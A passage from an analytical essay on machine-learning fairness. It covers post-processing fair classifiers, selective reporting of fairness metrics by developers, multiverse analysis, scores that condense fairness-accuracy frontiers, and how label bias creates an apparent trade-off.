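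Later research suggests ways around the need for group data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the best rule when the system can't see the group. For demographic parity, the rule gives each possible class i an adjusted score:

P(class i given x) + Σ over groups a of λ_{i,a} × [1 − P(group a given x)/P(group a)]

Here x is the information about the person, and the constants λ control the strength of the correction. If someone's data make them twice as likely as average to belong to group a, the bracket for that group is −1, which changes their score by −λ. The system then picks the class with the highest adjusted score. Zhang and colleagues give one method that applies the correction during training and another that applies it afterwards, and prove that both approach the same frontier as the amount of data grows.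 The second method still has to estimate people's groups from their other data, which some people may find no less intrusive than being asked.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that an adjustment after training could match training-time methods almost exactly. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) found more mixed results when it compared several after-training methods with neural networks trained under a bias penalty. On the Adult census data the networks did worse, because even the best one was much less accurate than the base model the other methods started from. Where the base models were closer in quality, the networks had a better frontier than several of the other methods. These results don't refute Cruz and Hardt, because the after-training methods in this comparison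 learned more general adjustments than group thresholds, but they show how much the base model can affect the ranking.

The most direct test of thresholds looks less encouraging at first. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The demographic parity difference started above 0.2 in 14 combinations, and the tool reduced it in only nine of them. It started below 0.05 in four, and the tool increased it in three of them, by about 0.02 at most.

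Measurement problems explain all five failures in the first group. Four disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set. The fifth came from a random forest that had memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on the same data didn't carry over to new people. Those thresholds raised its gap from 0.235 to 0.363, but thresholds chosen on separate data lowered it to 0.007. Cruz and Hardt had chosen their thresholds on separate data. Narla compared adjusting thresholds only with making no correction, so we can't tell from the study whether another method would have done better.

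### Testing until something passes

Suppose a lender's model has a true gap of 0.12, the limit is 0.10, and each test has a standard error of 0.02. The model has about a 16% chance of passing any one test. If the lender could run ten independent tests and report the best, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Repeated splits of one dataset overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the lender would still have a much better chance than with a single test. The same trick works with random seeds, metrics and group definitions. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two versions. In one, the developer keeps the metric but adds or removes demographic attributes until the result looks fair. In the other, the developer tries many metrics and reports only the favourable ones.

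Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, demonstrate this with data splits. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, using ten random splits into training and test data. These are the gaps for mortgage data from Boston:

| Model | Average over ten splits | Split with the lowest gap for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
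| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

In one example, logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but a developer who reported only the selected split could call it the fairest. On the German Credit dataset, its gap fell from an average of 9.22% to 0.80% on the best split. This second example is less striking because the dataset has only 1,000 people and the four models' averages were all between 8% and 10%, so no model was clearly the least fair.

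A lender can also choose to report results for a population on which its model has a small gap. Black and colleagues trained models on one Boston county and then tested them in a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in the first county, at 1.02%, but its gap in the second area was 5.94%, more than twice that of the support vector machine. A developer who tested only in the first county could report the random forest as the fairest model in good faith.

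Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, went further and varied almost everything at once. They borrowed a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made and run every combination. Their task was to predict who has public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the learning algorithm, the age bands and the cut-off, gave 61,440 models. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, which came from three further choices:

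- compare the racial majority with everyone else, or take the largest gap between any two racial groups
- keep every racial group in the test data, or drop the ones left out in training
- use all the test data, or one of six subsets, such as the residents of Los Angeles

For 94.51% of the models, the equalised odds difference varied by at least 0.9 depending on how the model was evaluated. For 5.80%, it ranged from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

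Tiny groups probably explain much of this, since the smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data. Narla found the same problem in COMPAS, where one model's equalised odds difference fell from 1.000 to 0.296 after the two smallest groups, with seven people and one person in the test set, were excluded. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage some of the choices they tested, such as dropping groups. The spread of 0.9 therefore shows how far a careless or dishonest evaluator could move the score, but it is a poor estimate of how far a careful one could.

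A flattering metric can mislead even when nobody has searched for the best system. In Narla's data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, which looks like a success. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from a change in what the thresholds were set to maximise, but a reader who saw only the ratio would not know the rise had happened.

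### Does publishing a frontier prevent this?

Publishing every method's frontier makes one kind of selective reporting harder, because a researcher can't choose a selection rule that happens to favour one method, and readers can apply their own. The lender with the 0.10 limit would also have to show how close its other settings came.

A developer can choose the metric, the groups and the test data before drawing a trade-off curve. Each of Simson and colleagues' 28 evaluations could produce its own curve, and a developer could publish the best-looking one. A full curve might seem more trustworthy than a single number even though it depends on the same choices.

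A frontier also gives a lender more settings to choose from, and the lender can report only the one that happened to pass. Model explanations can be selected in a similar way. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) show in *X-Hacking* that an automated search through many defensible models can find one whose explanation supports a conclusion the analyst chose in advance.

Developers have to try many models to find a fairer one, so banning the search would be a mistake. US discrimination law also gives firms a reason to search, because it can hold a firm liable if a less discriminatory practice would have served its business goal equally well. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. But it is misleading for the firm to report the best model's score from the search as if it were a fresh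 measurement.

Black and colleagues recommend cross-validation and confidence intervals for fairness scores, a record of every analysis, and a test plan registered in advance. They note that American courts have long expected people who claim discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that firms claiming to be fair should meet a similar standard. They also suggest that regulators test models on data the firm has never seen. Regulators would need to replace this data regularly, because firms can gradually adapt to it if it is reused.

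Simson and colleagues recommend that developers publish the complete results of a multiverse analysis, and warn against using it to find the evaluation with the best score. Re-evaluating one finished model in 28 ways requires no retraining. Even the full analysis can take much less computation than it seems to require, since a random 1% of the combinations identified nearly the same important choices.

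Another option is to publish the counts behind the rates. Han and colleagues suggest releasing a confusion matrix for each group, from which readers can calculate most of the usual metrics. This takes 4 × 28² = 3,136 numbers for the biographies, but only 16 for a yes-or-no decision about four groups. If the counts cover the intersectional groups, readers can add them up to get counts for broader groups, so the developer can't hide a disparity by merging groups. The developer would have to publish counts for each setting on the frontier, and very small groups might raise privacy problems. Readers would still have to trust the developer's choice of test data.

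## Can a frontier be condensed into a score without the same loss?

Frontiers for different methods can be hard to compare because they often cross. With accuracy and two gaps, they are also hard to read because the points lie in a three-dimensional plot. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that turn a whole frontier into one number. Özbulak and colleagues argue against reducing fairness to a scalar metric, but their framework also condenses a frontier into one number, by describing it with five scores and combining those into an area.

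### Five scores and a pentagon

The bank's settings K, L, M and N had accuracies of 0.86, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.76 and gaps of 0.20, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02. These are the five scores for that example:

| Score | What it measures | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | area (or volume) between the frontier and a bad reference point | 0.83 |
| Count | number of points on the frontier, divided by the highest number for any system in the comparison | 1.00 |
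| Share | points on the frontier as a share of all the points tested | 0.75 |
| Uniformity | how evenly the frontier's points are spaced | 1.00 or 0.63 |
| Spread | how much of the possible range the points cover on each measure, averaged over the measures | 0.14 |

To calculate the hypervolume, the evaluator replaces each gap with 1 minus the gap, so that higher is better on both measures. If the reference point is zero on both, K covers a rectangle of 0.86 by 0.80, L one of 0.83 by 0.90, and N one of 0.76 by 0.98. Together they cover

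0.76 × 0.98 + (0.83 − 0.76) × 0.90 + (0.86 − 0.83) × 0.80 = 0.832

M adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside L's. With three measures, the rectangles become boxes.

To measure uniformity, the evaluator counts how many other frontier points lie within a chosen radius of each point. The score is 1/(1 + D), where D is the standard deviation of those counts. With a radius of 0.10, none of the bank's points has a neighbour, so uniformity is 1. With a radius of 0.15, K and N have one neighbour each and L has two, so uniformity falls to 0.63 even though the points haven't moved.

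Özbulak and colleagues plot the five scores on a radar chart, where each score is a distance from the centre along its own axis. Joining the five marks gives a pentagon, and its area is the final score. The pentagon consists of five triangles, each with an area of ½ × sin 72° times the product of two neighbouring scores. Dividing by the largest possible area cancels the constants:

area = (count × share + share × uniformity + uniformity × spread + spread × hypervolume + hypervolume × count)/5

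The final score is therefore the average product of neighbouring axes. For the bank it is 0.52 with the smaller radius and 0.45 with the larger one.

### Three medical experiments

Özbulak and colleagues tested the framework on three sets of medical images, comparing two systems on each.

The glaucoma dataset has 3,300 maps of retinal nerve layer thickness from Asian, Black and white patients. Each system is a network that generates 25 models with different balances between accuracy and fairness. Training penalised the equalised odds gap between men and women in one system and between races in the other. The frontier has three measures: accuracy and both gaps.

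The chest X-ray set has 662 images, about half of them from people with tuberculosis. The retinal set has 5,164 images from 1,291 people, and the task is to detect disease caused by diabetes. On both sets the researchers compared DenseNet, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. The fairness target for both models was gender on the X-rays and obesity on the retinal images. The researchers measured utility with the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

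| Images | System | Hypervolume | Count | Share | Uniformity | Spread | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | Gender-trained | **0.76** | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Glaucoma | Race-trained | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.15 | **0.35** |
| Chest X-ray | DenseNet | **0.86** | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 | **0.29** |
| Chest X-ray | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
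| Retinal | DenseNet | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Retinal | Transformer | **0.70** | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.39 | **0.44** |

On the chest X-rays and retinal images, the system with the higher hypervolume also has the larger area. On the glaucoma images, the gender-trained system has the higher hypervolume, but the race-trained system has the larger area because it has more frontier points, a higher share of them and more even spacing. Özbulak and colleagues note the inconsistency and conclude that the race-trained system offers the better trade-offs. Yet after their simulations, they had described hypervolume as the more reliable measure and suggested that it could be the first basis for a decision.

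The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Only the retinal experiment used separate data to choose and to measure its operating points. In the X-ray comparison, the training penalised the gap in equalised odds, but the evaluation measured the gap in F1 scores. Özbulak and colleagues warn that F1 depends on how common the disease is in each group, so part of that gap may come from the patients and not the model.

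### What the area rewards

The order of the axes is arbitrary, but it affects the area. With the order hypervolume, uniformity, share, count and spread, the chest X-ray result changes from 0.29 against 0.26 to 0.25 against 0.26, and the transformer narrowly wins. This calculation uses the published scores, which are rounded. The winners on the glaucoma and retinal images stay the same in all 12 possible orders.

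A system's area can also change when another system joins the comparison, because each count is relative to the highest one. If a third system had three times as many frontier points as the DenseNet on the chest X-rays, the relative counts of the first two would fall to a third. The DenseNet's area would drop to 0.16 and the transformer's to 0.18, reversing their order although neither system had changed.

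A larger problem is that having many points increases the area, even if the points are bad. One of Özbulak and colleagues' simulations compares a system with a single fixed setting to an adjustable system with eight points on its frontier. The fixed system has the higher hypervolume, 0.24 to 0.09. But the adjustable system has the larger area, 0.43 to 0.12, and the researchers judge it better overall.

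Adjustability has some value, since a hospital may not know in advance which balance it wants. But the hospital will run only one setting at a time, and each of the adjustable system's eight settings covers less than half the area that the fixed system's only setting covers.

A perfect system would also score lower than the adjustable one. A model with perfect accuracy and no gaps would dominate everything else, so its frontier would be a single point. Under the paper's conventions for single points, it would score 1 for hypervolume, share and uniformity, 0 for spread, and 1/8 for count. Its area would be (0.125 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.125)/5 = 0.25, well below the adjustable system's 0.43.

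Bad systems can also score too well. Another simulation compares two fixed systems with hypervolumes of 0.35 and 0.04. Their areas are much closer, at 0.27 and 0.21, because each system has only one point and so gets the maximum score for count and uniformity.

Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the five scores equally may not suit every use, and let users swap scores in and out. They describe the count and share as auxiliary measures for cases where the other scores don't distinguish between the systems. An evaluator following that advice would look at hypervolume first and not need the pentagon for any of these comparisons.

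### A perfectly fair model that calls everyone ill

For the glaucoma systems, the paper also gives results for three of the 25 models. The gaps are equalised odds differences, measured by gender for the gender-trained system and by race for the race-trained one.

| Model | Gender-trained: accuracy | Gender-trained: gap | Race-trained: accuracy | Race-trained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
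| 10 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Model 25 has no measured gap in either system, and its results are consistent with calling every patient ill. Doing so would give about the same accuracy. If 54% of the test patients had glaucoma, it would also give an F1 score of 2 × 0.54/(1 + 0.54) = 0.70, which matches Model 25's score in both systems. Every group would have true and false positive rates of 100%, so all the gaps would be zero.

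The two scores leave little room for any other explanation. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × true positives/(2 × true positives + errors)

Özbulak and colleagues present model 25 as an example of trading accuracy for much lower unfairness, but its scores imply that it classified almost no healthy patients correctly. Its accuracy of 0.54 means that it was wrong for 46% of patients. At that error rate, an F1 of 0.70 requires true positives to be about 54% of patients, which accounts for nearly all of the model's correct answers. This is an inference from rounded scores, because Özbulak and colleagues do not list the models' predictions.

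Such a model contributes a lot to the hypervolume. If the reference point is the worst possible result (an accuracy of 0 and gaps of 1), a model with an accuracy of 0.54 and no gaps has a hypervolume of 0.54 on its own, compared with 0.76 for the whole gender-trained system. A clinic could therefore get most of that score without using any images. The model also increases the spread, because it extends the range of both accuracy and gaps. Someone looking at the frontier could see where this point lies and ignore it.

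### Do the scores show how gender and race interact?

Özbulak and colleagues' main complaint about scalar metrics was that they obscure the relationship between demographic attributes. The glaucoma experiment could have tested this by showing what happened to the race gap as training narrowed the gender gap, and vice versa. The three-dimensional plot includes both gaps, but the researchers say that looking at it isn't enough to tell the systems apart. The printed results for individual models include only the gap that each was trained to reduce. The researchers recommend examining the other gap too, but give no figures for it. Numerical evidence that improving fairness for one attribute can worsen it for another therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as Chen and colleagues' experiments and Amsterdam's welfare model.

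The five scores can't supply this missing information. Systems P and Q had the same accuracy and mirrored gaps: 0.02 by sex and 0.12 by race for P, and the reverse for Q. If both gaps use the same scale, the two systems have the same hypervolume, count, share, uniformity and spread, and hence the same area. The same is true of two whole frontiers that mirror each other. The framework would therefore show no difference in either case, although Özbulak and colleagues write that it gathers "all necessary information" for interpreting the difference between two systems.

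An evaluator could distinguish the mirrored systems by calculating two separate hypervolumes, one from accuracy and the sex gap and the other from accuracy and the race gap. But these wouldn't show how much one gap grows when the other shrinks.

### Moving the reference point

Hypervolume avoids the pentagon's worst problems, because adding a point can never lower it and a perfect system always gets the highest score. However, it depends on the reference point. Consider two invented settings:

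| Setting | Accuracy | 1 minus gap | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.60 = **0.57** | 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045 |
| Fairer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.20 × 0.30 = **0.060** |

The accurate setting scores higher if the reference point is zero on both measures, but a reference point of 0.5 on both gives the fairer setting the higher score. Either choice is easy to defend. Zero is the worst possible value, while an accuracy of 0.5 is what a coin toss achieves on a yes-or-no task, and an evaluator might think that a gap above 0.5 deserves no credit.

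The choice of reference point implicitly sets the weights. Narrowing the accurate setting's gap from 0.40 to 0.30 raises its hypervolume by a sixth when measured from zero, but doubles it when measured from 0.5. If an evaluator reports a hypervolume without the reference point, readers can't tell how much an improvement in fairness counted toward it.

### Areas under the curve

Other researchers score a frontier by the area under a curve. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, plot the highest accuracy available at each level of fairness, where fairness is 1 minus the gap. They take a weighted average of that accuracy across the fairness levels:

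score = ∫ accuracy(f) × w(f) df / ∫ w(f) df

Here accuracy(f) is the best accuracy among models with fairness of at least f, and w(f) is the weight on that fairness level. The models include one that gives everyone the same answer, so the curve always reaches perfect fairness. With equal weights, the area is the hypervolume measured from zero.

When all fairness levels have equal weight, the accuracy of a model with a gap of 0.20 counts at every level from 0 to 0.80, because the model also satisfies every looser limit. That range includes a gap of 0.50, which perhaps nobody would accept. Little and colleagues therefore use a step weight in their experiments, which ignores fairness levels below 0.80.

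The choice can reverse a ranking. The next table compares the bank's model with an invented rival, on the assumption that giving everyone the same answer has an accuracy of 0.50.

| | Accuracy, gap 0.20 | Accuracy, gap 0.10 | Accuracy, gap 0.02 | Equal weights | Step weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.842 | **0.769** |
| Rival | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | **0.866** | 0.728 |

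The rival is better only at a gap of 0.20, but with equal weights, that setting determines four-fifths of the range. The step weight counts only the part of the range where the bank's model is better.

Little and colleagues chose 0.80 because American regulators use an 80% threshold for disparate impact, and they call it an impartial basis for comparison. But the regulators apply the threshold to the ratio of two selection rates, while Little and colleagues apply it to 1 minus the difference between the rates. If a lender approves 10% of one group and 2% of another, the difference is 0.08 and the fairness score is 0.92, even though the ratio is 0.20, far below the regulators' threshold.

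In their experiments this hardly affects the main result. They combined many models into one by taking a weighted sum of the models' predictions, with a limit on the gap. On the Adult census data, the largest combination scored 0.866 for gender, compared with 0.836 for the best of three existing fairness methods. On the COMPAS data it scored 0.796 for race, compared with 0.641. Its curve was also the highest in the published plots, so almost any reasonable weights would put it first. (It had an advantage, since it included the three existing methods among its ingredients.)

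Han and colleagues use a similar area score to compare the four methods for classifying biographies, where the winner had depended on the selection rule. DADV scored 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. However, the curves for DADV and A-ADV cross, and Han and colleagues say that A-ADV is better under most conditions. DADV still scores higher because the area depends on how far apart the curves are as well as how often one is ahead. Its half-point lead is also weak evidence, because results varied a lot between training runs in this experiment.

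### A limit on separate scores

Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that there is a limit to how far a better choice of scores can solve these problems. They call frontier A better than frontier B if the two differ and, for every point in B, A has a point that is at least as good on every measure.

Their theorem covers problems with two or more measures that can take any real value. If each frontier is summarised by a finite list of scores, each computed from that frontier alone, no rule for comparing the two lists can identify frontier A as better in every case where it is better and in no other case.

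The proof compares the number of possible frontiers with the number of possible lists of scores. On a line where one measure falls as the other rises, no point dominates another, so any collection of points from the line is a possible frontier. There are more of these collections than there are lists of k real numbers, even though both are infinite. At least two different frontiers must therefore have the same list of scores.

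Call these frontiers A and B, and suppose A has several points, including a point z that B lacks. A is better than a frontier consisting of z alone, but B is not. Since A and B have the same score, the rule must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a frontier of at most 25 models. Zitzler and colleagues show that if the number of points is limited, one number can in principle encode them all, because the digits of their coordinates can be interleaved into one long decimal. A reader could recover the whole frontier from that number, but it would be useless as a score, since a higher value wouldn't mean a better frontier.

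A second theorem is closer to practice. If an evaluator wants "at least as good" to mean "at least as high on every score", they need at least as many scores as there are measures, even to compare single points. An evaluator measuring accuracy, a race gap and a gender gap would need at least three scores.

Hypervolume is useful because a better frontier always has a higher value. If frontier A has a higher hypervolume than frontier B, then B can't be better than A, but the reader still doesn't know whether A is better at every point or the two frontiers cross. Diversity measures such as spread and uniformity don't offer the same guarantee, because a better frontier can score higher, lower or the same on them, and neither does the number of points.

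Scores that compare two frontiers directly can avoid the limit. The additive epsilon indicator, for example, is the smallest amount that must be added to every measure of frontier A's points for A to match or beat all of frontier B's points. For the bank's model against its rival this is 0.04, because the bank's best accuracy at a gap of 0.20 is 0.04 too low. In the other direction it is 0.05. Both figures are positive, so the reader can tell that the frontiers cross and neither is better. If the first had been zero or negative and the second positive, the bank's model would have been better. However, ten systems would need 90 of these numbers, compared with ten hypervolumes.

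### Crossing curves in economics

Economists met the same problem when they compared income inequality between countries. A Lorenz curve shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If two countries have the same average income and one has the higher curve throughout, its income is more equally distributed. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, showed that such countries can be completely ranked regardless of the choice of welfare function only if their curves don't cross. When the curves cross, common measures such as the Gini coefficient can disagree, because they differ in how much weight they give to transfers among the poor and among the rich.

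Atkinson's remedy was to make the value judgement explicit. His measure asks what income, if everyone had the same, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. The answer depends on a parameter ε for how much the evaluator dislikes inequality:

equivalent income = [average of income^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

This is the same generalised mean that fairness researchers use to combine gaps, with an exponent of 1 − ε. Here are two invented countries with three people each:

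| | Incomes | Equivalent income, ε = 0.5 | Equivalent income, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 5, 6 | **3.59** | 2.20 |
| Country B | 2, 2, 8 | 3.56 | **2.67** |

The curves cross because the poorest person does better in B but the poorest two together do better in A. An evaluator with a mild dislike of inequality prefers A, and one with a strong dislike prefers B. Atkinson found that rankings of real countries were also highly sensitive to the strength of this dislike.

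Researchers still use the measures, with good reason. Winship and Schwartz, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, argue that traditional measures often give very different results and recommend Atkinson's to sociologists. Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, instead use weaker criteria to rank curves that cross. Each criterion holds for a family of inequality measures, so an evaluator can accept a ranking without choosing one measure.

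The comparison with fairness frontiers is imperfect because a country's incomes all exist at once, so it makes sense to add them up, whereas a bank will use only one of the alternative points on a frontier. If the bank must keep its gap at or below 0.20 and otherwise wants accuracy, it should buy the rival, whose accuracy within that limit is 0.90 rather than 0.86. The other model has the better step-weighted area because that measure also gives credit for settings this bank will never use.

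### Making the weights visible

The best defence of a score is that nobody can rank crossing frontiers without weights. A committee that chooses between two such frontiers has decided that some parts of the range matter more than others, whether or not it writes this down. A score with stated weights lets other people see that decision and challenge it.

Little and colleagues state this reply mathematically. Suppose somebody can rank every pair of curves, consistently and without sudden jumps, and never prefers a lower curve. Suppose also that the value they place on accuracy at some fairness levels doesn't depend on the accuracy at others, and that for flat curves value rises linearly with accuracy. Then some set of weights makes the area score reproduce that person's ranking exactly. The score still loses the shape of the curve, but under these assumptions it loses nothing that would change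 the ranking.

The assumption about separate fairness levels is the hardest to accept for a buyer who will run one setting. More accuracy at a gap of 0.02 may be worth nothing to that buyer if the setting at a gap of 0.10 is already excellent, but it could decide the purchase if that setting is poor. The assumption is more plausible for a researcher who wants a method to serve many users with different limits. The weights can then represent how common each limit is among those users.

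The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the weights. Little and colleagues say choosing them probably requires agreement among many of the people affected, and warn that a narrow process could give too much influence to decision-makers who already hold power.

Partial areas are a simpler way to state a preference. Han and colleagues calculate the area only over an acceptable part of the curve, for example where accuracy is above 0.49, or where fairness is above a chosen level. Most people can understand and dispute a limit like this more easily than a weight function. A minimum accuracy of 0.60 would also exclude the glaucoma model that appears to classify everyone as ill.

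Any of these scores is much more useful if the evaluator also publishes the frontier points used to compute it. A reader who thinks the minimum accuracy should be 0.70, or who cares only about gaps below 0.05, can then recalculate the area and see whether the same system still scores best.

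## Is there always a trade-off between fairness and accuracy?

The frontiers discussed so far count a decision as accurate if it matches the label in the dataset. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, a system that makes correct decisions about that group has lower measured accuracy, and the frontier shows a trade-off caused by the labelling errors. Several researchers think this explains much of the reported trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Others looked for a trade-off in public programmes and found almost none.

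### Accuracy on biased labels

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. The only labels are the judgements of recruiters, who recognised all 50 qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. They marked everyone else as unqualified, including the other 20 qualified women. This kind of error is called label bias. Here are five invented systems that an employer might use:

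| System | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy on recruiters' labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the recruiters | 50 qualified | 30 qualified | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Halfway | 50 qualified | 40 qualified | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrected | 50 qualified | 50 qualified | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wrong women | 50 qualified | 30 qualified, 20 unqualified | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
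| Levelled down | 30 qualified | 30 qualified | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

When the corrected system replaces the copy, accuracy measured against the recruiters' labels falls by 10 points, but true accuracy rises by 10 points. An employer who had only the recruiters' labels would see an ordinary trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

The three systems without a gap look identical on those labels, although one makes no mistakes and the other two are wrong about 40 people. So even an employer who knows that the labels are biased can't assume that closing the gap makes the decisions better.

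Switching to equalised odds doesn't solve the problem, because that metric also relies on the labels. Measured against the recruiters' labels, the copy has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it looks perfectly fair as well as perfectly accurate. The corrected system selects 20 of the 70 women whom the recruiters marked as unqualified and none of the 50 men, so its false positive rates differ by 0.29.

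### Simulations with known labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied the trade-off using data with both true and biased labels. They generated some datasets and made others from the COMPAS records, where they treated recorded reoffending as the true labels and added label bias of varying strength. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the biased labels, then evaluated them against both sets of labels.

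The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one on the biased labels, but they did better on the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias.

These simulations assume that the true labels are unrelated to the demographic attribute, and Wick and colleagues dropped some COMPAS records to satisfy this assumption. They concede that the argument can look circular, but reply that fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy even under this assumption, since a classifier that decides at random is also fair. When they kept the unequal base rates in COMPAS, the fairness methods lowered accuracy on the true labels when the label bias was weak, and raised it only when the bias was strong enough.

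The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). According to the meta-review, the reviewers found both the technical contribution and the experiments weak, but thought the ideas were more interesting than those in most papers.

### Students with two sets of labels

Defrance and colleagues ran a similar test on real data. Their dataset records how other people guessed each of 856 students would do at school and how the student actually did. They trained models on the guesses, much as an employer might train on recruiters' judgements, and evaluated the models against both the guesses and the actual results.

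Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual outcomes. Fairness methods with a better trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the outcomes, so a developer who had only the guesses would probably have picked a poor method. Drawing full frontiers wouldn't have helped, because they would have been based on the guesses too.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranking. With 200 students in a test set and accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Testing all the methods on the same students removes some of that noise, but the five random splits draw on the same 856 people, so they add less evidence than five new samples would. The actual outcomes may also be somewhat biased, and people who guess for a research dataset may make different mistakes from officials whose decisions have consequences.

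Still, the reversal matches the simulations, and here the true labels were not simulated. Defrance and colleagues want more datasets of this kind, which are rare and often small. They also consider the American census data free of label bias, though not of other biases, so the reversal may not occur in the many experiments that use census tasks.

### Correct labels but unequal information

A trade-off can also come from the data when every label is right, if the features predict outcomes less well for one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, measure how well the features separate the two outcomes within a group. They use a quantity called Chernoff information:

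C = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) × P₁(x)^u

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features x among people with negative and positive outcomes. Roughly, the higher C is, the fewer errors the best classifier makes.

Suppose a bank uses a credit score to predict repayment, and half of each group would repay. In group A, defaulters score 1 on average and repayers score 4. In group B, the averages are 1 and 3. Within each group, defaulters' scores and repayers' scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For such curves, C is the squared distance between the averages divided by 8, so C is 1.125 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

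| Rule | Threshold | Repayers refused | Defaulters accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, most accurate | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Group B, most accurate | 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Group B, adjusted | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |

The bank can refuse the same share of repayers in each group (equal opportunity) by lowering group B's threshold to 1.5, but this raises its error rate for that group from 15.9% to 18.8%. Dutta and colleagues prove that when separability differs between the groups, imposing fairness on the best classifier worsens their measure of accuracy for at least one group.

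They also prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair classifier is the most accurate. In the example, moving the average score of group B's defaulters from 1 to 0 produces one. The threshold of 1.5 is then halfway between the group's two averages, which makes it the best threshold, and the error rate is 6.7% in both groups. Dutta and colleagues think of such distributions as the data we might have had without the extra noise in the disadvantaged group's records, which could come from unequal opportunities in the past, for example.

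The analysis assumes that the labels are correct, that both outcomes are equally common in each group, and that the amount of data is unlimited. It also assumes that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when both are measured against people's true abilities, which nobody observes directly. The theorem proves that ideal distributions exist, but it cannot establish whether they describe the real applicants with the noise removed.

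The loss of accuracy is also more serious here than in the hiring example, where the recruiters' labels were wrong and the corrected system lost nothing by departing from them. The bank's labels are right, and a threshold of 1.5 would mean lending to 31% of group B's defaulters, even if the scores might have been different in a fairer society.

Better information could remove this conflict. If adding rent payments made group B's repayers and defaulters as easy to tell apart as group A's, the bank could have an error rate of 6.7% in both groups. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition for when extra features make the two outcomes easier to tell apart.

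Dehdashtian and colleagues provide some evidence that missing information can matter a lot. In their cheekbones task, they compared the best trade-off available from the photographs with the best trade-off for a system given the correct answers. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the system given the answers stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. Accuracy from the photographs was about 20 percentage points lower where they allowed large gaps between groups, and about 40 points lower where they required small ones. The extra 20 points lost to fairness therefore came from the limits of the photographs, or of the method that estimated the curve.

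### Which fair world?

Measuring accuracy against unbiased data requires deciding what unbiased data would look like. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty in *How to be fair?* with an invented dataset of 100 candidates. I'll call the positive label "suitable".

| Degree | Men marked suitable | Women marked suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
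| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

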